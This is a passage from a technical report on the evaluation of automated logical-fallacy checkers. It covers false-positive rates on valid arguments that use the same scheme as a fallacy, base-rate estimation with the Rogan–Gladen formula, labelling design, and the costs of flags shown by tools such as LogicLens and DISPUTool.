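| Reddit comments | 30 | 1 | 17 | 12 |
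| MAFALDA (merged datasets) | 63 | 1 | 29 | 33 |
| Argotario (an educational game) | 60 | 0 | 21 | 39 |

Only 3 of the 183 items were scheme-matched. This share is uncertain, partly because the samples are small. One item in 30, for example, is compatible with a true share of about 0.6% to 17%. The annotators also often disagreed about which items were scheme-matched. Even so, a checker could pass nearly all of the 183 items by detecting that they don't follow a pattern associated with a fallacy, without assessing whether such a pattern was used correctly.

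### One fallacy and two valid arguments

To test that judgement, Singh and colleagues started from benchmark fallacies and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write two valid arguments for each, one matched and one wrong-scheme. In the example of the talk-show host who says that summers will keep getting hotter, the matched argument would reach the same conclusion but cite a climatologist. The wrong-scheme argument would stay on the topic of hot summers but use a different scheme, perhaps generalising from sixty years of readings at many weather stations. (This example is not from the dataset.) Both arguments keep roughly the length and casual tone of the original.

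Gemini wrote every argument from scratch. Editing the fallacy instead, as in the closest of Singh's earlier training pairs, would have kept much of the original wording, making it impossible to tell whether a checker was reacting to the scheme or to the leftover words. A different model, DeepSeek-V3, then removed arguments that did not follow the instructions. This left 655 matched and 738 wrong-scheme arguments for CoCoLoFa, which Singh and colleagues released with a smaller set for Reddit as Scheme Foils.

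A raw false-positive rate on generated arguments depends on the prompt and filter used to generate them. Singh and colleagues therefore also measured how often a checker gave each argument the label of the original fallacy. If polished machine-written text merely confused the checker, it would do so for both kinds of argument. Only a checker that responds to the scheme would call the climatologist argument an appeal to authority but give the weather-station argument some other label.

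The audit's main checker was ModernBERT, a small language model trained on CoCoLoFa to choose between eight fallacy types and "none". It gave the original fallacy's label to matched arguments 40.9 percentage points more often than to wrong-scheme arguments. It labelled wrong-scheme arguments with the fallacy corresponding to their own scheme 85.9% of the time, and with the original fallacy 0.4% of the time. The classifier recognised schemes well, but it often labelled arguments as fallacies even when they used the scheme correctly.

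Besides the scheme, the two sets differ slightly in how they were checked. DeepSeek checked whether matched arguments answered their critical question, but did not check wrong-scheme arguments this way. Three people reviewed 40 of the wrong-scheme arguments and judged 77.5% valid. The classifier flagged 93.5% of wrong-scheme arguments. At that rate of validity, even if it had correctly flagged every invalid argument, it would still have flagged about nine in ten of the valid ones.

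### The rates, and what happens under a yes-or-no prompt

The next table compares false-positive rates on each benchmark's own valid class with those on matched arguments. The three general-purpose language models had no special training for the task and chose from the same eight fallacy types or "none".

| Checker | Benchmark's own valid class | Matched arguments |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, trained and tested on CoCoLoFa | 16.6% | 58.9% |
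| ModernBERT, trained on CoCoLoFa, tested on Reddit | 16.3% | 42.9% |
| ModernBERT, trained and tested on Reddit | 5.7% | 62.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, CoCoLoFa | 24.1% | 37.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, CoCoLoFa | 53.9% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, CoCoLoFa | 32.5% | 33.0% |

Unfamiliarity with the source does not seem to explain why the classifier struggled with matched arguments, because training on Reddit comments widened the gap on Reddit from 26.6 points to 56.3. The Reddit-trained model has by far the lowest false-positive rate on a benchmark's own valid class, but one of the highest on matched arguments.

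Qwen's results are almost the same in both columns, but it still gave the original fallacy's label to matched arguments 25.5 points more often than to wrong-scheme arguments. The gap was 31.0 points for Sonnet 5 and 45.6 for Haiku 4.5. So all three models recognised the schemes, but Sonnet 5 and Qwen raised fewer false alarms on matched arguments than the trained classifiers did.

The result reversed with a yes-or-no prompt. Sonnet 5, Qwen and Haiku 4.5 flagged matched arguments less often than CoCoLoFa's own valid comments, by 7.7, 25.6 and 33.2 points respectively. Singh and colleagues explain that a model choosing from eight types has to leave most comments that fit none of them unflagged. A yes-or-no question has no such restriction, so the model can flag any apparent flaw. Some of those extra flags may be right, because the linguists agreed poorly on CoCoLoFa's "none" comments.

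A yes-or-no answer doesn't name a fallacy, so it can't show whether a model would pick the original fallacy's label. The evidence that the language models confuse a scheme with its misuse therefore comes from a prompt that asked them to name a type. All three models also answered without reasoning first, and a model that worked through the critical question might do better. An operator who plans to ask for "yes" or "no" can't assume that matched arguments will be harder, and would need to measure the false-positive rate on both groups with that prompt.

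### Touché's look-alike arguments

Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026), a contest in an annual series on computational argumentation, used valid arguments chosen to be difficult. The organisers took Reddit comments from the corpus by Sahai and colleagues and selected each non-fallacious one because its reasoning resembled a particular fallacy. For example, a legitimate appeal to authority is tagged as resembling the fallacious kind.

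Singh and colleagues ran their CoCoLoFa-trained classifier on all 473 of these arguments, and it flagged 26.2% of them. That is more than the 16.3% it flagged in the Reddit corpus's own valid class, but less than the 42.9% it flagged among matched Reddit arguments. When it flagged a Touché argument, its label matched the fallacy the argument was supposed to resemble only 15.1% of the time. Arguments chosen because they look like a fallacy are evidently a looser test than arguments written to follow the fallacy's scheme and answer its critical question.

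Touché also helps rule out writing style as the main cause of the gap. The organisers supplied each comment in its original form and in a tidier version that included context from the thread. The tidier version raised the classifier's false-positive rate by only 1.6 points, compared with the 16.7-point gap between Touché's arguments and the matched ones.

The contest runs had very different operating points on look-alike arguments. According to Touché (2026), the best run on the ordinary text caught 78.3% of fallacies and flagged 16.9% of valid arguments, while the tenth-placed run caught 92.2% and flagged 55.1%. At a base rate of 20%, switching from the best run to the tenth-placed one would add 11 false alarms for each extra fallacy caught, so it would be worthwhile only if a miss were more than 11 times as bad as a false alarm. The organisers' language-model baseline caught 77.4% of fallacies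 and flagged 77.1% of valid arguments, which is no better than chance.

Some runs in the combined ranking did far better, and the best had a TPR of 96.5% and an FPR of 5.1%. These runs used text that the organisers, knowing the correct labels, had rewritten to make the reasoning more explicit. No operator will receive arguments in that form, so only the results on the ordinary text are useful for choosing a checker.

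### How much the constructed rates can bear

The classifier would have been right to flag any matched arguments that were really subtle fallacies, but such arguments explain very little of the gap. Three volunteers who had not seen the classifier's output judged 72 of the arguments that DeepSeek had kept, and by majority vote they found 67 (93.1%) valid. The classifier flagged 30 of the 53 CoCoLoFa arguments (56.6%) that the volunteers had confirmed as valid.

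Naturally occurring arguments support the same conclusion, although there are few of them. Singh and colleagues searched the benchmarks' valid classes by hand and picked 25 candidates, and the annotators accepted 10. Adding the 3 from the random samples gave 13 scheme-matched arguments. The classifier flagged 7 of these, or 54% (95% interval 29% to 77%), compared with 19.1% of the other genuine arguments and 5.9% of the items that weren't arguments.

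Singh and colleagues warn against expecting a rate of 58.9% or 62.0% in deployment, because both figures depend on the generator as well as the classifier. For example, Gemini also wrote the valid arguments in their wrong-scheme set, and these also use a scheme correctly, but the classifier flagged about 90% of them. The prompts probably account for much of the difference. Gemini had to make the scheme recognisable to a reader in the wrong-scheme arguments, while in the matched arguments it had to vary its phrasing and avoid formulas such as "studies show". People on a real forum may signal their reasoning more openly than in the matched arguments, or less openly.

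### The false-positive rate as a mixture

The overall false-positive rate is an average over the kinds of valid argument in the sample. If m is the share of valid arguments that are scheme-matched, then

FPR = (1 − m)·FPR_other + m·FPR_matched

For the CoCoLoFa classifier, we can take an FPR of 58.9% on matched arguments and 16.6% on the others. If 10% of the valid arguments are matched, the overall FPR is 0.9 × 16.6% + 0.1 × 58.9%, or about 21%. If 50% are matched, it is about 38%. (CoCoLoFa's valid class already contains a few matched arguments, and correcting for them would lower both results by about a percentage point.) The next table shows the effect of these FPRs at a base rate of 20%, assuming a round figure of 85% for the TPR rather than a measured one.

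| Share of valid arguments that are matched | FPR | Precision | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoLoFa's own mix | 16.6% | 56% | 1.28 |
| 10% | 21% | 50% | 1.02 |
| 50% | 38% | 36% | 0.56 |
| 100% | 58.9% | 27% | 0.36 |

If a false alarm is exactly as bad as a miss, the checker is worth using on CoCoLoFa's own mix, because the break-even ratio is above 1. With the same checker and the same share of fallacies, it is barely worth using with 10% matched arguments, and at 50% readers would be better off without it.

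A cap on the false-positive rate has the same weakness. Suppose 3% of a benchmark's valid arguments are matched arguments, and an operator raises the threshold until the checker flags 5% of all the valid ones. The checker could be flagging 4% of ordinary valid arguments and 40% of matched ones. On a forum where half the valid arguments are matched, the same threshold would flag 22%. The operator could raise it again, but if correct appeals to experts score as high as fallacious ones, each increase will make the checker miss many real fallacies as it removes false alarms.

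Which of two checkers has the lower false-alarm rate can even depend on the mix of valid arguments. On the Reddit benchmark's valid class, the Reddit-trained model flags 5.7% and the CoCoLoFa-trained model 16.3%. On matched Reddit arguments, the rates are 62.0% and 42.9%. The CoCoLoFa-trained model therefore raises fewer false alarms once matched arguments make up more than about 36% of the valid ones.

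Someone setting a threshold needs to know how often matched arguments occur in deployment. Singh and colleagues write that this frequency is irrelevant, which is fair for their claim about benchmarks, since a test without any matched arguments can't show how a checker handles them. To estimate the frequency, the operator can take a sample of their own valid arguments and sort them as in the audit. About 400 would be enough to estimate a share near 10% to within three percentage points. With separate false-positive rates for matched and unmatched arguments, the operator can then recalculate the overall rate whenever the mix changes.

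### A threshold for each fallacy type

The classifier gave the original fallacy's label to matched arguments more often than to wrong-scheme ones, but the gap varied by type of fallacy. It was between 31.8 and 73.1 percentage points for six of CoCoLoFa's eight types, 19.4 for false dilemma and 10.7 for appeal to nature. A single threshold may therefore be too low for appeals to authority and needlessly high for appeals to nature.

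Separate thresholds for each fallacy type, like those in the EVALITA entry by Labruna and Papadopulos, could correct this. To set one by weighing false alarms against missed fallacies, the operator needs examples of that fallacy and valid arguments that use the same scheme. The base rate is also specific to the scheme. For appeals to authority, it is the share of arguments citing an authority that do so fallaciously, which may be low on a science forum and high in advertising.

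In the worst case, a checker gives good and bad appeals to authority the same scores. A flagged appeal is then no more likely to be fallacious than an unflagged one. If one in ten such appeals is fallacious, flagging them all is worthwhile only when a false alarm is at most a ninth as bad as a miss. Otherwise the operator should turn off flags for appeals to authority or find a checker that can answer the critical question.

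Collecting the data for this takes a lot of annotation. Measuring an FPR of about 20% to within five percentage points takes roughly 250 matched arguments per type, or 2,000 for eight types. At the benchmarks' rate of 3 in 183, annotators would have to read about 120,000 valid items to find 2,000. Searching for likely candidates is faster, but the annotators rejected 15 of the 25 that Singh and colleagues had picked by hand. Searching also tends to find arguments that are easy to recognise, and the checker may flag those more often than the rest.

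Scheme Foils offers about 80 free matched CoCoLoFa arguments per type, enough to measure a rate near 20% to within about nine points. The volunteers confirmed every sampled argument for six of the types, but only 77.8% for appeal to authority and 66.7% for hasty generalisation. If a third of the "valid" generalisations are fallacious, correct flags on them will count as false alarms and push the threshold too high. An operator who can relabel only part of the set should start with those two types.

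## How often arguments are fallacious, and how to estimate it

So far this report has assumed a base rate of 50%, 20%, 5% or 1%. The choice matters because the tuned Llama-3.1-8B breaks even at a cost ratio of 2.6 when one argument in five is fallacious, but at 0.11 when one in a hundred is. The people who build published datasets decide, directly or indirectly, how many fallacies the datasets contain, so those proportions may not be realistic base rates.

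### Why a dataset's share of fallacies is not a base rate

Singh made half of the 300 Reddit arguments fallacious by design. Yeh and colleagues told each crowd worker whether to write a fallacy. *Illuminating Logical Fallacies with the CAMPFIRE Corpus* (Blodgett, Bonial and colleagues, 2025) reports that Sahai and colleagues built their Reddit corpus by searching for comments that mention fallacies and having crowd workers filter the results. That method favours threads where someone had already complained about an argument. For *A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation* (2024), Mouchel, Paul and colleagues had ChatGPT write four fallacious arguments for each of 1,968 valid ones, so 80% of the arguments in their training set are fallacious. These are sensible ways to collect enough examples, but the resulting proportions don't show how common fallacies are in ordinary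 text.

The mix of fallacy types is no more reliable. Mouchel and colleagues copied theirs from LOGIC, an earlier collection that they describe as reflecting real-world scenarios. According to Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli (2025), in *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation*, LOGIC came from online quizzes. Faulty generalisations make up 18% of the copied mix, but they made up 80% of the fallacies GPT-4 flagged in arguments generated by a Llama-2 model that Mouchel and colleagues had trained only on valid arguments.

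The CAMPFIRE corpus comes closer to a real base rate because Blodgett and colleagues labelled whole documents clause by clause, including the clauses without fallacies. In the three documents that all three annotators labelled, they agreed on 14 fallacies after discussion. The paper gives the number of clauses as 194 in one place and at least 222 in another, so the share is about 7% or 6%. Even this figure comes from documents that Blodgett and colleagues picked to represent the channels through which misinformation spreads.

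### The fallacy fork

Some philosophers doubt that clear fallacies are common enough to be worth counting. Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci (2015), in *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious*, argue that any definition of a fallacy faces a dilemma they call the fallacy fork. One example is *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, the inference that A caused B because B came after A. If the speaker means that the order of events proves the cause, the argument is plainly invalid, but hardly anyone argues that way. Even a committed homeopath doesn't think that recovering after one pill is proof by itself.

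If the definition also covers arguments that conclude only that A probably caused B, real examples are common, but many of them are reasonable. Someone who feels sick a few hours after eating a mushroom has good grounds to suspect it, because some mushrooms are poisonous and poisoning causes nausea. If the same person gets airsick easily and is on a plane that has just taken off, the grounds are weaker. The strength of the inference depends on how likely the sickness was without the mushroom and whether there is a plausible mechanism, neither of which is part of the argument's form.

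In *The Fallacy Fallacy*, an essay in the magazine Persuasion, Boudry extends the point to personal attacks. If a drug's maker paid for a study, that doesn't prove the study wrong, but it is a good reason to treat the results with caution. Boudry writes that he came to doubt the theory through teaching critical thinking, when he sent students to find fallacies in newspapers and political debates. They began to see fallacies everywhere, but most of their examples turned out not to be fallacies on closer inspection. When he tried the exercise himself, he found almost nothing, and he concluded that people who have to find fallacies lower their standards until they do. In *Why Fallacies Don't Exist*, he asks why teachers illustrate such supposedly common errors with invented examples.

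This is one teacher's recollection, without counts, and someone looking for clear-cut cases will pass over the doubtful ones. But the warning about lowering the standard for what counts as a fallacy applies directly to annotators, who often receive a list of fallacies and a text to search for them.

Theorists who work with argumentation schemes accept that form alone doesn't make an argument fallacious. Boudry and colleagues report Douglas Walton's view that the error in post hoc reasoning is leaping to the conclusion without considering other factors that might defeat it. They find this view disappointing because it leaves nearly all the work of identifying fallacies still to do. That is a strong objection to a theory meant to provide a shortcut, but a weaker one to counting fallacies, because labellers can answer the critical questions for each argument. In the Scheme Foils audit, volunteers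 judged 93% of the sampled matched arguments valid, so people can often recognise a scheme used correctly, at least when the writer has been told to answer the critical question and leaves less unsaid than in real arguments.

Another school, pragma-dialectics, defines fallacies as breaches of the rules for an ideal critical discussion. Boudry and colleagues argue that this approach faces its own version of the fork.

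Blodgett and colleagues give annotators explicit tests for each fallacy. For a slippery slope, an annotator must find a starting event and a resulting event, and check that both are intentional, that the second is a more extreme version of the first, and that the text presents the first as an indirect cause of the second. An example is the claim that if we allow pet cats, somebody will soon have a pet alligator. Pairs of annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.72 to 0.89 on whether a clause contained a fallacy at all, which is high for this task. Kappa was 0.47 to 0.72 on which fallacy it was, excluding clauses that both annotators judged to contain none.

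Part of this agreement came from avoiding hard cases. Blodgett and colleagues replaced the straw man with a narrower label, because recognising a straw man requires knowing what the opponent thinks. They kept reliance on outside knowledge to a minimum throughout. The fork is about arguments whose quality depends on such knowledge, so the tests show that people can agree on a narrowed set of fallacies but do not settle the wider dispute.

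The base rate therefore depends on the definition of a fallacy. Nearly every everyday argument counts if falling short of proof is enough, but almost none do if the speaker must also claim to have proved the conclusion. An operator has to choose a definition before reading any posts.

### What two annotators found in 1,440 posts

People who label fallacies in social media posts tend to find many. Ramponi and colleagues' two annotators marked 11,064 passages as fallacious in the Italian Twitter posts later used at EVALITA, or about 3.8 per post for each annotator.

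Two features of the dataset push this number up. First, it consists of the ten posts with the most likes and retweets for each month and topic, with limits on repeated authors, and widely shared posts may be more emotional than the rest. Second, its list of 20 fallacy types is broad. Loaded language, appeal to emotion, vagueness and name calling together make up 63% of the labels. Helwe and colleagues left some similar types, such as flag waving, out of MAFALDA because they regard them as rhetorical techniques rather than fallacies.

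A stricter list might keep only the eight types that concern the inference itself: causal oversimplification, cherry picking, circular reasoning, false analogy, false dilemma, hasty generalisation, slippery slope and straw man. These account for 12% of the labels, or roughly one label per annotator for every two posts. That is far fewer than 3.8 per post, but still hard to reconcile with Boudry's search, which found almost no fallacies.

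Counts from political debates are harder to use. Ramponi and colleagues list a dataset of 1,989 labelled fallacies from US presidential debates, but estimating a base rate requires dividing that count by the number of arguments checked.

The base rate also depends on whose labels are used. Ramponi and colleagues had their two annotators discuss differences over five rounds, which took about 380 hours of work in all. The annotators corrected careless mistakes but kept their labels where they really disagreed. In one post, about an American study of a fast-spreading mutation, both marked an appeal to authority and vagueness. The first annotator also marked a hasty generalisation and an unsupported claim, while the second added an attempt to sow doubt.

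| Fallacy types | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 types | 5,279 | 5,785 |
| Loaded language | 1,064 | 1,420 |
| Vagueness | 536 | 802 |
| The eight inference types | 738 | 592 |
| False analogy | 147 | 92 |
| Straw man | 67 | 42 |

The second annotator marked 10% more fallacies overall, but the first marked 25% more fallacies of the eight inference types. Neither is consistently stricter, so an operator can't correct for the difference by scaling all the counts up or down.

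Straw man counts are easy to convert into base rates because few posts can contain two straw man labels. The average label covers 36 words or symbols, and the average post has 41. The first annotator's labels give a base rate of 4.7% of posts, and the second's give 2.9%. If one annotator's label is enough, the rate is between 4.7% and 7.6%, depending on how often they marked the same posts. If both must agree, it is at most 2.9%. With the same TPR and FPR, using the first annotator's labels instead of the second's would make the break-even cost ratio about 1.6 times as high. In practice the TPR and FPR would change too, because they depend on the same labels.

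Most datasets give each passage only one label, which hides this range. Helwe and colleagues cite a corpus of news articles on which agreement between annotators rose from 0.26 to 0.60 after the annotators reconciled their labels. Reconciling removes mistakes, but it can also remove honest differences of opinion. In MAFALDA, Helwe and colleagues instead let a passage have several acceptable labels, which may include "no fallacy". Their example is a politician who says, "Are you for America? Vote for me!" Some readers will infer that the only alternative is being against America and see a false dilemma, while others won't. Counting such passages first as fallacious and then as not fallacious gives an upper and a lower estimate of the base rate.

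### Counts for text written by language models

A checker that screens a model's output needs the base rate of fallacies in that output. In a preliminary study, Mouchel and colleagues asked three models for short arguments on 100 topics, giving them only the topic and which side to take. They repeated the test with a longer prompt that defined logical fallacies, gave two examples and told the models to avoid them. GPT-4 judged the results.

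| Model | Flagged, plain prompt | Flagged, prompt with definitions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 21% | 14% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 18% |
| Llama-2 7B | 55% | 21% |
| Llama-2 7B with retrieved Wikipedia passages | 37% | 19% |

All three models date from 2023, so their rates are a poor guide to the models of 2025 and 2026, but they do show how much the rate varies with the prompt and the topic. The longer prompt cut Llama-2's rate by more than half. A version of Llama-2 that Mouchel and colleagues had trained to write arguments had a rate of 34.5% on one set of topics and 58% on another. Anyone who checks a current model should therefore measure the rate again, with the prompts and topics that its users will bring.

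The shortness of the arguments may also have raised the counts. The model with the 34.5% rate was trained on arguments of 5 to 20 words, which leave little room for evidence, and most of its reported fallacies were faulty generalisations. Mouchel and colleagues' example of a false cause is someone who says they have never had the flu because they take vitamins every day. Boudry and colleagues would probably ask how often this person could have expected to catch the flu anyway.

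GPT-4's judgements need checking too. Mouchel and colleagues showed crowd workers its answers and asked whether they agreed. The majority agreed with 95.5% of the answers, which is reassuring, though people who see an answer first may be inclined to accept it. An agreement rate also combines both kinds of error. A judge that flags valid arguments could have the same rate as one that misses fallacies, though the first would make the estimated number of fallacies too high and the second would make it too low.

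Such counts can differ widely between systems, as they did in the EVALITA contest. Dividing a system's recall by its precision gives the ratio of the number of labels it assigned to the number the annotators assigned. The results Ramponi and Tonelli report for the same 288 test posts imply that a system based on OpenAI's GPT-5 family would count about 0.8 times as many fallacies as the annotators. Labruna and Papadopulos's entry with separate thresholds would count about 2.5 times as many, and the weaker of the organisers' baselines about 0.4 times as many.

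### Correcting the flag rate

If the checker's error rates are known, a short calculation removes their effect on the count. Let q be the flag rate, the share of all arguments that the checker flags. Some of those flags fall on fallacious arguments and the rest on valid ones, so

q = π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR

Multiplying out the second term and collecting the terms in π gives

q = FPR + π·(TPR − FPR)

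and solving for π gives

π = (q − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. The denominator is Youden's index J.

As an illustration, take the 21% flag rate for ChatGPT's arguments. GPT-4's TPR and FPR on them are unknown, so the calculation borrows the rates of two other checkers from Singh's Reddit test. With the tuned Llama-3.1-8B's TPR of 98.0% and FPR of 9.3%, the estimate is (0.21 − 0.093)/(0.980 − 0.093), or about 13%. With the tuned Llama-3.3-70B's TPR of 98.7% and FPR of 18.7%, it is (0.21 − 0.187)/(0.987 − 0.187), or about 3%. Out of 21 flags, about 13 would be right in the first case and only 3 in the second. (Neither estimate is a measurement of ChatGPT. They show how much the answer depends on the judge's false-positive rate.)

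The corrected estimate is still uncertain because its inputs are. The tuned Llama-3.1-8B's FPR could plausibly be anywhere from 5.6% to 15.1%, and that alone would move the first estimate from about 17% to 7%. A flag rate of 21 in 100 is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 14% to 30%. Even if the error rates were exact, the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 23%. With the 70B model's error rates, the true share could be zero, because the interval includes flag rates below that model's FPR of 18.7%.

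Dividing by J magnifies every error in the flag rate, q. For the DeBERTa classifier trained only on CoCoLoFa, J is 0.20, so an error of three percentage points in q becomes 15 points in π. A checker this weak is useless for estimating base rates, however many arguments it checks. The formula gives a negative number when the checker flags a smaller share of arguments than its FPR. A small negative value can be chance, but a large one means that the FPR was measured on valid arguments unlike the local ones, which the Scheme Foils audit showed can easily happen.

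Comparing two groups of arguments is safer than estimating either rate, as long as the checker has the same TPR and FPR on both. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the separate FPR term and leaves

π₁ − π₂ = (q₁ − q₂)/(TPR − FPR)

For Llama-2, the longer prompt lowered the flag rate by 34 points. The real fall would be about 38 or 43 points, depending on which of the two borrowed pairs of error rates is used. These estimates are much closer together than 13% and 3%, so the evidence that the longer prompt helped is better than the evidence for any single rate in the table. That evidence would be weaker if the prompt also changed the style of the arguments in a way that affected GPT-4's false alarms.

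### Sampling and labelling local text

To estimate the base rate for a particular forum or model, an operator should first choose the unit to count, which should be whatever the checker will flag. The unit affects the rate because one bad clause makes a whole post count as fallacious but is only a small share of the post's clauses. The operator should then draw a random sample from the text the checker will receive, without searching for keywords or picking popular posts. If 20 of 400 randomly chosen arguments are fallacious, the estimated base rate is 5%, with a 95% interval of about 3.3% to 7.6%.

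A random sample of this size contains few fallacies, so it gives a poor estimate of the TPR. Sampling flagged and unflagged arguments separately makes better use of the labellers' time. In the invented example below, a checker has scored 10,000 arguments, and labellers read 200 of those it flagged and 400 of those it did not flag.

| Checker's decision | Arguments | Labelled | Fallacious among those labelled | Estimated fallacies |
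|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,400 | 200 | 70 | 490 |
| Passed | 8,600 | 400 | 4 | 86 |

The estimated total is 576 fallacies, a base rate of 5.8%. The TPR is 490/576, or 85%, and the FPR is 910/9,424, or 9.7%. Pooling the 600 labels without weighting them would give a base rate of 74/600, or 12%, which is too high because flagged arguments are over-represented among them. Each label has to be weighted by the number of arguments it represents, which is 7 if the checker flagged the argument and 21.5 if it didn't.

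Labelling only the flagged arguments is enough to calculate the break-even cost ratio at the current threshold, which here is 490/910, or 0.54. It isn't enough to tell whether a lower threshold would be better, because that depends on the fallacies the checker missed. An operator who labels only flagged arguments won't find those fallacies and might assume there are none.

Four missed fallacies are too few for a precise estimate. The true share of fallacies among unflagged arguments could be from about 0.4% to 2.5%, which puts the TPR between roughly 94% and 69%. Labelling more of the unflagged arguments narrows this range. Dividing them by score and sampling more heavily just below the threshold also helps, with weights adjusted to correct for the uneven sampling. A slightly lower threshold would catch the fallacies missed there, whereas almost no threshold would catch a fallacy that scores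 near zero.

The labellers should not see the scores or flags, and should read flagged and unflagged arguments in mixed order. Boudry's experience with his students is a reason to make "no fallacy" an ordinary answer and never to set a target number of fallacies to find. For each argument they call fallacious, labellers can record which critical question it fails. This discourages labelling by form alone and makes disagreements easier to discuss.

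At least two people should label each argument independently, and the operator should keep each person's original labels after any discussion. The operator can then calculate the expected loss from errors at each candidate threshold separately for each labeller. If the same threshold has the lowest expected loss for every labeller, their disagreement doesn't affect the choice. Otherwise, labelling more arguments won't settle the matter, and the operator has to decide which labeller's standard the checker should follow.

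Once the local TPR and FPR are known, the Rogan–Gladen formula can turn each month's flag rate into a new estimate of the base rate. But a rise from 14% to 20% may mean that there are more fallacies, or that people are citing experts more often and the checker is wrongly flagging those citations. Labelling a few dozen new flags will usually show which. If precision has fallen sharply, the extra flags are mostly false alarms, and lowering the threshold would add more of them.

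## Flags shown to readers: LogicLens, DISPUTool and the cost of a false alarm

An operator who knows the local base rate and the checker's error rates still has to judge how much harm a wrong flag does. Even when the flag is only advice, that depends on who sees it and what they do with it. The harm can be very small if the reader considers the flag and makes up their own mind.

### What two tools show their users

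LogicLens is a commercial tool that marks weak reasoning on web pages and in social media posts. It runs as a Chrome extension, an iPhone app and a Discord bot, and has more than 80 categories, including fallacies, missing context and persuasive wording. The company's home page, *Reasoning Checker for the Web*, gives the example of a news sentence about "so-called misinformation". The tool marks it as loaded language, explains that "so-called" adds doubt without evidence, and suggests more neutral wording.

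Another screen adds up a user's flags over 30 days. In the sample on the home page, loaded language accounts for 21 flags, or 42%. This is a share of the flags, so it doesn't measure how much of the user's reading was loaded. The total includes false alarms.

LogicLens' launch post, *The Socrates in your Browser* (2025), presents the tool as giving readers context and letting them decide what is true. Its Chrome store listing, *Logic Lens (BETA)*, has a similar disclaimer and showed only 29 users for a version updated in March 2026. The company claims to outperform ChatGPT and "even trained experts" but gives no figures with the claim. It does not appear to have published error rates or a threshold, so users can't estimate how many of the tool's flags will be wrong.

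DISPUTool, described in *DISPUTool 3.0* (Goffredo, Dore and colleagues, 2025), is a research system for US presidential debates. Users can browse 44 televised debates in which people have marked the fallacies by hand, and compare the candidates. They can also paste in a debate text of their own. The system then highlights each passage it classifies as fallacious, assigns it one of six types (ad hominem, appeal to authority, appeal to emotion, false cause, slippery slope or slogan) and shows a rewritten version.

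Goffredo and colleagues report an F1 of 0.739 for the detector, averaged over the classes. They don't report a false-positive rate, and it can't be calculated from F1 alone. The detector has no threshold to adjust, because it takes the highest-scoring label. If "no fallacy" scores 0.4 and the six fallacy types share the other 0.6, the detector can still choose "no fallacy" even though the passage is more likely fallacious than not.

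In one DISPUTool example, a candidate regrets that people have said "very divisive, dark things" about Muslims. The system labels this an appeal to emotion and rewrites it to say that numerous statements about Muslims have caused division and concern. The flag is debatable, because the candidate is describing what other people said, and "dark" may be a fair description. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) object to treating emotion as a fallacy in itself, since someone whose house is burning has good reason to be afraid. Their objection matters a good deal for DISPUTool, because appeals to emotion make up 58% of the fallacies labelled in its debates.

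The rewriting model was trained on 747 repaired arguments, all of them cases of loaded language, flag waving, or appeals to pity, fear or popular opinion. None were slippery slopes or false causes. Seventeen volunteers rated 15 rewrites by the best models in each test condition, giving them an average of 4.17 out of 5 for suitability and 3.76 for cogency. Showing a rewrite probably makes a false alarm more harmful, because the reader sees a sound argument next to a "correction" it didn't need. The reader can still see the original, though, unlike when a program removes fallacies automatically.

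### An accuracy figure that users can see

Lim, Kim and Perrault (2025) designed Iffy-Or-Not, another research extension, to highlight five types of fallacy and to offer web searches and questions about each highlighted passage. Its description does give users an accuracy figure, 84%.

That figure comes from a test on 531 fallacies, originally collected from quiz websites, and 99 plain scientific facts. The published counts imply that the model, Llama 3 8B, flagged 519 items and named the right fallacy for 438 of them (84%). A user could expect 84% of the highlights on a page to be right only if fallacies were as common there as in the test.

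The same counts give a TPR of 97.0% and an FPR of about 4%, or 4 of the 99 facts. With these rates and a base rate of 5%, about 56% of highlights would fall on a fallacy, and about 47% would also name the right one. These figures are optimistic, because a checker is less likely to flag a plain fact by mistake than a valid argument. In Singh's Reddit test, the slightly newer Llama-3.1-8B flagged 20.7% of valid arguments when its prompt included worked examples, as Iffy-Or-Not's does. At that FPR, about one highlight in five would fall on a fallacy.

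Lim and colleagues had also planned to detect hasty generalisations and red herrings, but dropped both because the model did poorly on them. Dropping them was a sensible way to avoid false alarms without changing a threshold.

### Who bears each error

| Where the flag appears | Harm from a false alarm | Harm from a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Note on the writer's own draft | The writer rereads a sound passage and may weaken it | The writer publishes a fallacy |
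| Highlight that only the reader sees | The reader distrusts a sound argument | The reader accepts a bad argument |
| Label that everyone sees | Many readers distrust a sound argument, and its author faces a public accusation | Many readers accept a bad argument |

A bigger audience multiplies the harm to readers from both kinds of error, so it doesn't change the cost ratio by itself. The harm to a wrongly accused author does change it. Suppose a false alarm does a reader a quarter as much harm as a miss, and does the author another half as much for each reader who sees it. The ratio is then 0.25 for a private highlight and 0.75 for a public label. At a base rate of 5%, the tuned Llama-3.1-8B from Singh's test breaks even at 0.55, so it would be worth using for the highlight but not for the label. (These costs are invented.)

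Writers checking their own drafts can tolerate much lower precision. They know what they meant and often have the evidence at hand, so they can dismiss most wrong flags in seconds. If a false alarm is a twentieth as bad as a miss, the same checker is worth running on text where more than about one argument in 200 is fallacious.

Only the person using LogicLens sees its highlights, but totals for a named speaker or publication are closer to public labels. Arizona State University's *When facts aren’t enough* describes Skeptik, a tool that marks nine types of fallacy in news articles, and reports that the tool found more fallacies in articles from more biased outlets. Those outlets may well commit more fallacies, but they may also use more emotional language in their valid arguments, and a checker that reacts to such language would flag those too. Anyone publishing a ranking of outlets should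 first measure the false-positive rate separately at each end of the ranking.

### Whether it helps that a person decides

Readers protect themselves from false alarms only if they reject wrong flags more often than right ones. Let a be the share of correct flags that a reader accepts, and b the share of wrong flags. After the reader's decisions, the TPR is a·TPR and the FPR is b·FPR, so the break-even cost ratio is

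(a/b) · π·TPR / ((1 − π)·FPR)

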